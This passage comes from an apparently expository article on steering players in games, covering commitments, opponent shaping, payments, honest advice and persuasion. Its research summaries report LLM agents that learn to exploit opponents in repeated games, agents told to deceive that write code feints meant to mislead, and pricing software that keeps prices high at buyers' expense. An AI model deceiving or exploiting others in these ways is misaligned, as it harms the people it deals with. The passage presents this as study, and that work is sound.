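Matching in the commons game, x₂ = x₁, is a rule of the same kind but much less harsh. Player 2 gets −2.079, the same as it would get as an ordinary Stackelberg leader taking 1/2. Player 1 also gets −2.079, compared with −2.773 against such a leader. Player 2 must be bound by the rule but needs no conjecture. The arrangement is also stable because only one player reacts.

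Several things could bind player 2. Its owner could install software that nobody can change during the season, an authority could issue a licence that ties its permitted catch to player 1's, or player 2 could leave a deposit that it loses if the two catches differ. Player 2 must also be able to observe player 1's catch before finishing its own fishing, and player 1 must be able to check that the rule is binding. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) lists the credibility of incentives among the main lines of work on such rules in control theory.

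A leader can also use a credible rule against the follower. If player 2 commits to taking 0.1 plus 3.5 times whatever player 1 takes, player 1's best choice is 0.1. Player 2 then takes 0.45, and the payoffs are −3.101 for player 1 and −1.597 for player 2. Player 1 would be far better off at the Nash equilibrium, but under this rule any other choice would lower its payoff further.

Economists who study contracts usually let the follower reject a bad offer. Groot and colleagues point out that the control version of the game has no such option. In *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012), they add that researchers have paid little attention to how well the follower does. A coordinator that wants willing players would have to add a minimum payoff for each player as a constraint.

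A coordinator with some control over the resource can carry out the reactions itself. Groot and colleagues describe a 1981 model in which a government leads in this way, aiming for an efficient outcome while several firms compete among themselves. In the commons game, the coordinator could announce that it will close off one unit of the remaining stock for each unit of total catch above 1/2. Each player then expects the stock to fall by two units for every extra unit it takes, just as it would with b = 1. In the only equilibrium, each player takes 1/4 and the coordinator doesn't have to close anything off.

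But if player 1 takes 0.30 anyway, the coordinator has to destroy value to keep its word, which hurts both players. A coordinator that cares about the players' total payoff would rather not punish, and the players may know that. Groot and colleagues note that one well-known design with this kind of punishment does not settle how much the leader loses by carrying it out. The rule also requires power over the resource, which a coordinator that only sets beliefs does not need.

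### People facing a machine that reacts

People can learn a real reaction without being told what it is. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) ran three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 people playing against a machine. A journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

Each person moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1. The machine chose a number m, which the person never saw. The screen showed only a rectangle whose height represented the person's current cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

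½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

for the person and

½m² + h² − hm

for the machine. Chasnov and colleagues chose these functions so that different theories of play predict clearly different outcomes. The costs in the table follow from the two functions.

| Predicted outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
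| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In each experiment, t-tests compared the median actions from the trials with the predicted points at the 5% significance level.

One experiment varied how fast the machine adapted, using seven speeds. The machine adjusted m 60 times a second to lower its own cost. At the slowest setting, it stayed at −0.2, its Nash action, and people's actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg point but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, the machine copied h immediately, and people's actions differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium but not from the Stackelberg point.

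The fastest machine matches the person's action. People responded as if they held the conjecture b = 1, although nobody had told them that a rival existed. When the machine adapts faster, the person also becomes the leader and can choose an action knowing where the machine will end up. In this game, leading benefits the person without making the machine worse off.

In another experiment, the machine estimated the slope of the person's reaction to it. It followed a straight-line rule for m as a function of h in one trial, shifted the whole line slightly in the next, and calculated the slope from the resulting change. Then it adopted the rule that would be best if the estimate were right, and repeated the process ten times. In theory, this leads from the Stackelberg point to consistent conjectures, with each step near the end roughly halving the remaining distance.

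As predicted, neither the person's slope nor the machine's differed significantly from its consistent value by the last iteration. The actions still differed significantly from both the Stackelberg point and the consistent one. Judging by the test statistics, they had moved about two thirds of the way from the first to the second for people and three quarters for the machine. The machine's cost rose as its estimates moved it towards consistency, another case in which a player with accurate beliefs ends up worse off.

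The last experiment matters most for steering. The machine's rule was a line through its own optimum, so it only had to choose the slope. It tried two slopes in successive trials and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost, without ever estimating the person's cost function. Play moved from the Stackelberg point to near the machine's optimum, which raised the person's predicted cost from 0.080 to 0.096. That is still well below the Nash cost of 0.144, which the person would face with a machine that never reacts.

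The predicted final slope is 5/11, and the formula for designed conjectures gives the same number from the derivatives of the person's cost at the machine's optimum. So a machine can find this slope by trial and error, whereas a coordinator would need to know the player's payoff function to compute it.

The evidence that play reached the optimum exactly is weaker. The final actions didn't differ significantly from the optimum, but the p-values were 0.06 and 0.07, and the slopes did differ from their predicted values. The published statistics also look as if they come from nine people rather than 20, because each t statistic is about three times its effect size. With 20 people, the ratio would be about 4.5, as it is in the experiment on estimated reactions, and the remaining gap of about 0.7 standard deviations would have been significant.

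The steering itself seems more robust. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting slope, with nine optima for the machine and with cost functions that weren't quadratic, and each time play moved towards the machine's optimum.

These results apply to a third-party coordinator only if it controls one of the players. It can then steer the other player through real reactions, without sending a message or being trusted. The results don't show whether people would accept a coordinator's statement about a rival, since nobody made one. People who could see the machine's actions might also have resisted, for instance by accepting a higher cost for a while to force the machine to change its rule. Participants had little reason to do so here, because everyone received $2 whatever their cost. Displaying part of the cost landscape instead of only the current cost can also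 change the outcome of a similar game, as *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) shows.

### Shaping how another agent learns

The machine in the last experiment changed its rule slowly enough for a person's behaviour to settle between changes. Researchers on multi-agent learning use the same idea, which they call opponent shaping, when one agent chooses its behaviour to influence what another agent learns.

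This line of work began in 2018 with LOLA, the rule by which an agent anticipates its opponent's next learning step. Two agents that use LOLA can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But LOLA requires the agent to know the opponent's learning rule, depends on noisy estimates of second derivatives and covers only one step ahead. A 2022 method called M-FOS avoids these problems by letting the agent play through many of its opponent's updates and learn from experience which behaviour brings the most reward in the long run. A 2024 successor, SHAPER, does the same with a single recurrent network in place of two linked agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) also draws on this work.

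*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One player, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after each 20-round game to increase its own score. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games, to increase its total score across them. The shaper saw the last round's actions and a running count of past outcomes as text, so it could learn how its play affected its opponent's later behaviour.

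The table shows average scores per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the Stag Hunt, every pair with a shaper hunted the stag, which is what a coordinator would want. Among pairs of ordinary learners, nine out of ten settled on hunting hares, for about 1 each, and one in ten hunted the stag, for about 4 each, which gives the average of 1.30. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so once the shaper had moved a pair to the better one, neither player had a reason to leave.

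In the other games, the shaper used the same ability against its opponent. In Chicken, two players drive at each other and each prefers that the other swerve. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less.

The opponent's score of 0.10 there reflects poor learning as well as good shaping. An agent that always defects gets at least 1 in that game, whatever its rival does, and an agent that chooses heads or tails at random breaks even on average in matching pennies, so no correct belief about the shaper's reactions could justify the opponents' play. The opponents were small models that were given only the previous round, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to exploit.

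The shaper's reactions are real because it keeps its weights fixed while its opponent learns. The slower learner leads, as the person did against the fast machine. A coordinator could place its own shaper among the agents, but it would need to choose the shaper's goal carefully. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects, so they instead raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation above its reward for any other outcome. Every pair then cooperated, and the ordinary learner scored 2.86 instead of 1.00.

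### Reactions that come later

Players who meet repeatedly can react to each other without a binding rule, because each can respond in the next round. The simplest such strategy is to copy the other player's last action. A reaction that comes a round late counts for a little less. In the commons game, if player 1 values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, and player 2 always takes what player 1 took last time, player 1's best steady catch is K/(3 + δ). The delay therefore reduces the effective slope of player 2's reaction from 1 to δ.

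With K = 1 and δ = 0.9, each player takes about 0.256 and gets −2.080, which is almost the full gain over the Nash equilibrium. Even a player that values the next round only half as much as the current one behaves as if b = 1/2.

The prospect of future rounds makes the copying credible, but only if player 2 has a reason to keep copying. Against a player 1 that never reacts, player 2 would do better to take more. If both copy, each has a reason to continue, but a slip then passes back and forth between them forever, so practical versions forgive after a while, as the strategy in Kang's experiment did after three rounds. Such strategies can harm anyone who benefits from competition between the players. For example, two water owners who copy each other's output keep the price high for their customers.

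### Pricing software as a commitment

Pricing software can make a reaction faster and more credible. A program that checks prices every few minutes matches a competitor's discount automatically, without relying on a manager who might decide not to carry out a threat to match it.

In the price experiments, each of two sellers sells 100 − 3p + q units at its own price p when its rival charges q. At the Nash equilibrium, both charge 20 and earn 1,200. Suppose seller 2 installs software that always sets its best price given seller 1's, while seller 1 changes its price once a week. The software's speed alone makes a small positive conjecture true, because if seller 1 raises its price, the software will follow part of the way. Seller 1 knows this and charges 20.6, and the software charges 20.1. Seller 1 then earns 1,201 and seller 2 earns 1,212, both slightly more than before, although the software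 has no instruction to cooperate.

If seller 2's software matches seller 1's price exactly, seller 1 does best by charging 25. Each seller then earns 1,250, which maximizes their joint revenue. A shared schedule of price experiments led to the same price by giving both sellers a false estimate of demand, but here the estimate is right. A seller that tests its rival's reaction or looks up its rival's price will become more confident that undercutting doesn't pay.

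The software doesn't need to match price increases. Suppose both sellers charge 25 and seller 2 promises to match any lower price. Seller 1 won't cut its price, because seller 2 would follow, and it won't raise its price either, because 25 is already above its best response to seller 2's price. If seller 2 advertises the promise as a price guarantee, customers will enforce it by asking for refunds. Undercutting first would bring seller 2 about 1,302 until seller 1 responded, so seller 2's software must also rule that out.

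The buyers lose in every version of this. At a price of 25, they pay a quarter more than at the Nash equilibrium, and each seller sells 50 units instead of 60. The sellers need no agreement, and the promise that keeps the price up looks to each customer like protection against paying too much. Since the belief is true, a regulator would have to restrict the reaction itself, for example by limiting how quickly a seller's software may respond to a rival's price.

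### Agents that read each other's code

A program can also prove how it will react by revealing its source code to its rival. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by replacing its own.

In the commons game, both players could submit a program that takes 1/4 if the other program is an exact copy of it and 1/3 otherwise. Two copies get −2.079 each. A player that submits anything else faces a rival that takes 1/3, so it can get at most the Nash payoff of −2.197. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, and neither player has to trust the other. Unlike a similarity score, the comparison can't be forged as long as the code that the players read is the code that runs. However, two programs that differ only in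 a comment don't count as copies. Theorists have proposed more tolerant programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They gave 12 models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the class names were hidden and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

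That is good evidence that models can follow unfamiliar code. But a player that always cooperates never provokes a program that punishes defection, so a model could do well on this test without being able to predict what its rival would do after a defection. That ability matters most for a conjecture, because an agent needs it to know whether restraint is worthwhile.

In a further experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each agent wrote ten versions of its program, and before writing each new version it saw its opponent's previous one and the results. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and gain a point for each coin they pick up, but lose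 two when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often, and only they used feints (code written mainly to mislead its reader) to any extent, but they did not do much better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, whose losses to the other two kinds were moderate.

Most of the cooperation seems to have come from repetition, with readable code playing a smaller part. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of past moves.

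Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if higher scores led to more copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score replaced both. So readable code doesn't ensure that cooperative agents survive.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that both players could read everything. If only player 2 can read its rival's code, it can check whether the rival will take 1/4 whatever happens and, if so, take 3/8 itself. Readable code can also harm people outside the game. Two sellers could each submit a program that charges customers 25 if the other seller's program is identical and 20 otherwise, and neither could gain by replacing it. But a regulator that obtained the code could read the condition that keeps the price at 25, which it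 could not do if the sellers relied on hidden schedules or private messages.

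## Steering with payments or honest advice instead

A coordinator that controls none of the players can't make them react the way others believe they will, but it can promise them money or give them honest advice, and neither method requires a false belief. If the target is already an equilibrium, payments can be cheap and advice can be free. The commons optimum is not an equilibrium, so holding players there with payments costs money in every round, and advice alone can't hold them there.

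### Promises that cost nothing to keep

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outside party that can't change a game's rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players trust it to pay.

In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast one and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outside party wants them to split up, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other agent does, agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one, so they split up and the outside party pays nothing.

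A dominant action is best whatever the others do, so a player who has one needs no conjecture about their reactions. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of making a target dominant is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it, which is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies this method to transport operators and extends it to continuous choices.

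Promised payments can also give agents a reason to collude. If both agents choose the fast provider, agent 1 gets 13, including its payment, and agent 2 gets 3. Their total of 16 is more than the 10 they get by choosing different providers, so both gain if agent 1 shares the money. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave collusion to future work, and add that a technical failure could also force the outside party to pay.

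### Paying players that learn

Learning agents may take a long time to discover a dominant action. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) ask what it costs to guide them. Their coordinator knows the game, watches no-regret learners play it repeatedly, and can pay them after each round. The coordinator succeeds if play approaches the desired equilibrium and the average payment per round approaches zero.

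*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a stag hunt in its experiments, which shows how this works. The table gives one hunter's payoff, and the last two columns include the coordinator's payments.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare | Other hunts stag, with payments | Other hunts hare, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
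| **Hunt hare** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Without payments, this game has the same two equilibria as the earlier stag hunts. A hunter does better hunting the stag only if the other hunts it more than two thirds of the time, so pairs that start out cautious tend to end up hunting hares.

The coordinator pays 1 to a hunter who hunts the stag alone, and a bonus of 0.1 to anyone who hunts the stag. With these payments, hunting the stag is better by at least 0.4 whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunters have learned this, the coordinator pays only the two bonuses. It could leave out the bonus in this game, because the bonus matters only when a player would otherwise be indifferent between the target action and another.

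The size of the bonus determines how fast the payments can fade. Let ε be a learner's average regret, its shortfall per round from the best fixed action. The learner loses at least the bonus α in each round it plays off target, so it can do this in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds. The average payment is then at most α + ε/α, up to constants. A large bonus is expensive, but a small one leaves learners off target for longer. Setting α = √ε balances the two. For standard algorithms, ε shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, so both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4).

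With the constants left out, the bonus is 0.1 for a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.01 for a run of 100 million. Total spending still grows, from about 1,000 to about a million.

No fixed total budget is enough for every horizon. Zhang and colleagues prove this with players who, after an initial period, stay at a bad equilibrium except in rounds when the coordinator's offers make it unstable. In each of those rounds, the players collect more than half a unit between them. A coordinator with a budget of 100 can move them off it at most 200 times, so they play the bad equilibrium in all the other rounds. They still count as no-regret learners, because staying there is their best reply to each other. This is a worst case, and many ordinary learners would remain at a good equilibrium once they reached it.

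### Games with several moves

In the stag hunt, the coordinator sees both players' choices. When players move in turn, it may see only the moves they made, not what they would have done if play had gone differently.

Zhang and colleagues construct a stag hunt for n players to show why this matters. In most rounds, one randomly picked player chooses alone and gets 1/2 for choosing the hare or nothing for choosing the stag. In the remaining rounds, the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. If anyone chooses the hare, the round ends immediately and everyone gets nothing. If all choose the stag, each gets 1.

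Suppose everyone hunts hares. The coordinator wants to reward a player for choosing the stag without having to keep paying once everyone hunts the stag. It can do so only when that player moves first in a group round and the next player chooses a hare. With ten players, this happens in one round in 110, so the payment has to exceed 5 to outweigh the hares the player gives up. The required payment grows with the number of players, so no fixed cap on payments works for every game.

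Steering remains possible if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T. The coordinator pays a small bonus when everyone follows the target, and a large sum to those who followed it when somebody else didn't. The large sum grows like T^(1/8), the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8), and the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4). Progress is slow, since running ten thousand times as many rounds only cuts the bound on the average payment to about a third of its earlier value. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm for poker exactly to the target.

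Large promised payments also make collusion more attractive. If a loyal player receives 8 whenever its partner strays, two players could take turns straying and share the money.

### The running cost of the commons optimum

Payments fade in these results because the target is an equilibrium, so players have no reason to leave once they are there. To hold players at the commons optimum with K = 1, the coordinator has to pay each of them the 0.118 they could gain by deviating. It pays this in every round, which comes to 236 payoff units for the two of them over 1,000 rounds. (Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula needs finite payoffs, so the coordinator would have to keep catches between limits such as 0.01 and 0.49. The limits do not affect the price.)

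Each player's gain from moving from the Nash equilibrium to the optimum is also 0.118, since both amounts happen to equal ln(9/8). A coordinator that values the players' payoffs and its own money equally therefore only breaks even.

The coordinator does better with a less ambitious target. Among equal divisions, the best target is about 0.293 each. At that target, each player gains 0.088 over Nash and the coordinator pays each only 0.030, so it gets three quarters of the original optimum's benefit for a quarter of the payment. If the coordinator doesn't mind the expense, because the money goes to the players, the original optimum remains the better target.

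Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, account for this trade-off when choosing the target. Their coordinator maximises its own payoff minus what it pays, and it may keep paying forever if the improvement is worth the money. They prove that with some no-regret learners, the coordinator cannot do better in the long run than the best combination of target and payments, even if it knows the game perfectly.

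### Advice that players have reason to follow

A coordinator can also recommend actions. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974, the coordinator draws a joint action from a distribution that everybody knows and privately tells each player its own part. The obedience constraint requires that each player do best by following any recommendation it might receive, given what that recommendation reveals about the others' recommendations and assuming the others obey.

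In the example with two service providers, the coordinator could toss a fair coin to decide which agent gets the fast provider. An agent that hears "fast" knows that the other heard "slow", so it expects 6 from obeying and 2 from disobeying. An agent that hears "slow" expects 4 from obeying and 3 from disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. Without the coin, in the only equilibrium that treats them equally, each chooses the fast provider 80% of the time and gets 3.6 on average.

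Steering players to a mixed equilibrium, in which they randomise between actions, can require advice. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments whose average shrinks to zero over time aren't always enough on their own. A player that randomises is indifferent between those actions, so it has no incentive to choose them in the right proportions. If the coordinator randomises instead and recommends an action to each player, the players only have to follow their recommendations, and the same kind of payments can teach them to do so.

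In the commons game, however, honest advice achieves nothing. When a player changes its catch, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the sum

ln(x₁) + ln(x₂) + ln(K − x₁ − x₂).

With K = 1, this sum curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, where each player catches 1/3. If a scheme ever recommends other catches, at least one player would gain on average by always moving its catch slightly from the recommended amount towards 1/3. The scheme then fails the obedience constraint, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

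The designed conjecture reaches 1/4 because it makes each player believe that taking more would change what the other takes. Honest advice can't create that belief. A player told to "take 1/4" may correctly infer that the other was told the same, but it also knows that taking more won't change the other's recommendation.

### Telling players about the world

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion (2011) covers cases where players know less than the coordinator about the game itself. As *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes it, a sender commits in advance to a rule for turning facts into signals, and a receiver acts on what the signal implies.

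Suppose a third of a seller's units are good. A good unit is worth 2 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is 1. A buyer with no other information expects a value of 2/3 and refuses to buy. Now the seller commits to recommending every good unit and half of the bad ones, and the buyer knows this. Half of the recommended units are good, so a recommended unit is worth 1 on average and the buyer is just willing to pay for it. The seller therefore sells two thirds of its units.

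The buyer's estimate that a unit is good rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after a recommendation and drops to zero without one. The seller recommends two thirds of the units, so the estimates still average 1/3. The average equals the initial estimate under any signalling rule that a Bayesian receiver knows, so if some signals raise the estimate, others must lower it. If the seller recommended more than half of the bad units, a recommended unit's expected value would be below its price, and the buyer would ignore the recommendations.

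In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested this limit in a competition where language-based agents trade with a changing pool of other agents and humans. In 7,391 games of 20 rounds, their sellers recommended every good unit and a randomly assigned share of the bad ones, from none to all. In games where a Bayesian buyer would keep buying even if the seller recommended every unit, doing so raised sales from 61% to 81% of units, about half the predicted gain. In games where such a buyer would stop buying, recommending every unit lowered sales by about 7 percentage points.

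Those sellers had not announced a rule, so buyers judged them by experience. Buyers facing a seller that recommended everything bought 78% of units in the first round, but by the sixth round they bought no more than the 46% bought by those facing an honest seller. A coordinator that persuades without a credible rule will probably lose influence in the same way.

Controlling what players know about the world can help in the commons. Suppose the stock is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and only the coordinator knows which. If it tells the players, each takes a third of the stock, which averages 0.333. If it always stays silent, each takes 0.3 for fear of emptying a small stock, and the average amount left rises from 0.333 to 0.4. But the players can no longer adjust to the stock, so their average payoff falls slightly, from −2.238 to −2.264. Silence is therefore better suited to a coordinator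 that wants to conserve fish than to one that wants to raise the players' payoffs. The coordinator must stay silent whether the stock is high or low, because if it spoke only when the stock was low, players would soon learn that silence meant a high stock.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's Bayes-correlated equilibrium combines both kinds of advice, since each private recommendation can depend on facts that the players don't know. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that their payments can steer learners to any such equilibrium. The set of these equilibria is large, but it excludes any outcome that requires a player to be wrong about how the others would react.

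### Learning what players want

All of this requires the coordinator to know the players' payoffs. It could try to measure them by raising the payment for an action until a player switches to it. But a no-regret learner responds to its whole history, so earlier payments can delay the switch and spoil the measurement.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this with a coordinator that starts by paying the same for every action, then keeps shifting payment away from whichever action the agent chooses. Because the agent seeks the highest total reward, all its actions end up worth about the same to it once payments are included. If action A is worth 0.8 to the agent and action B 0.3 before payments, the coordinator ends up paying 0.5 more for B on average, which reveals the difference. To measure one agent among many, the coordinator sends the others signals and pays them well to keep their actions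 fixed.

The number of rounds grows as a power of the number of joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, so the method suits small games. The results are also purely theoretical.

Yorulmaz and Başar remove the influence of history by labelling each test as a new context and assuming that agents learn separately in each one. The coordinator can then search for the payoff difference directly. It keeps a range that must contain the difference, tries one bonus on each side of the midpoint, and narrows the range according to how often the agent takes the action. The method works even when the coordinator sees only the path of play, and it steers the players while still learning about them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left this problem open.

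In 20 simulated runs of the stag hunt, the hunters learned to follow recommendations almost at once. The recommendations took much longer to improve, so the hunters first followed nearly random advice and only gradually moved to the stag. In ten runs of a simplified poker game, payments and both measures of error also fell over 50,000 rounds. The theoretical guarantee is less practical because, for two players and 50,000 rounds, its settings require a bonus of about 0.26 per round and promised payments of up to about 62, in games where nobody can earn more than 1.

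Neither method protects the coordinator from owners who understand the test. An owner could make its agent hold out for a larger bonus, much as the users in Kolumbus and Nisan's paper enter false costs.

### Learning how players learn

In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) assume the coordinator knows the payoffs but not the agents' learning rule. Their agents are Markovian, meaning each update depends only on the current strategy and rewards. They argue this fits people better than no-regret learning, because people rely heavily on recent experience. The coordinator has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It can practise on simulations but has only one attempt with the real agents.

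In one test, two agents played a stag hunt for 500 steps and learned either slowly or fast. A payment plan counted as successful if the agents ended very close to the best outcome.

| Payment plan | Success with slow learners | Cost | Success with fast learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
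| Works out the type during play | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A coordinator usually fails if it overestimates how fast agents learn, and overpays by almost half if it underestimates. A coordinator that updates its estimate avoids most of the failures and most of the overpayment.

Another test included agents that slow their learning when payments are high, so that they can collect money for longer. There were ten agents, each of one of three possible types, which gave 59,049 combinations for the coordinator to distinguish. By choosing payments carefully, it identified the types almost perfectly in 30 steps, compared with more than 300 when payments were random. The coordinator has to offer enough to make the greedy agents slow their learning, since otherwise they look like all the others.

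Huang and colleagues score only the agents' final strategies and the money spent to reach them, not whether the agents keep those strategies after payments stop. Two players who both hunt stag would have no reason to switch, but players in the commons game who each take 1/4 would start to take more.

### The four methods compared

The table uses the commons game with K = 1 for its examples.

| | Reachable targets | Information the coordinator needs | Running cost | Incentive to cheat |
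|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief-setting** | Almost any, including 1/4 each | Each player's payoffs near the target, and how far it trusts the coordinator | No payments, but the coordinator must keep players from testing the belief | A player that ignores its belief gains 0.118 per round |
| **Real commitments** | Any target that a credible rule makes best for the other player, including 1/4 each | The other player's payoffs, or enough trials to find the rule, and both players' actions | Monitoring and enforcement | The player facing the rule gains nothing by deviating, but the player bound by it would gain by breaking it |
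| **Payments** | Any, including 1/4 each | Payoffs, or many rounds in which to learn them, and the players' actions | Close to zero on average if the target is an equilibrium; 0.236 per round in total at 1/4 each | A lone deviator gains nothing, but players may exaggerate their temptation, learn slowly or collude |
| **Honest advice** | Correlated equilibria, which here means only 1/3 each; more if the coordinator knows facts that the players don't | Payoffs, and a private channel to each player | None | A lone deviator gains nothing, but players may misreport their payoffs beforehand |
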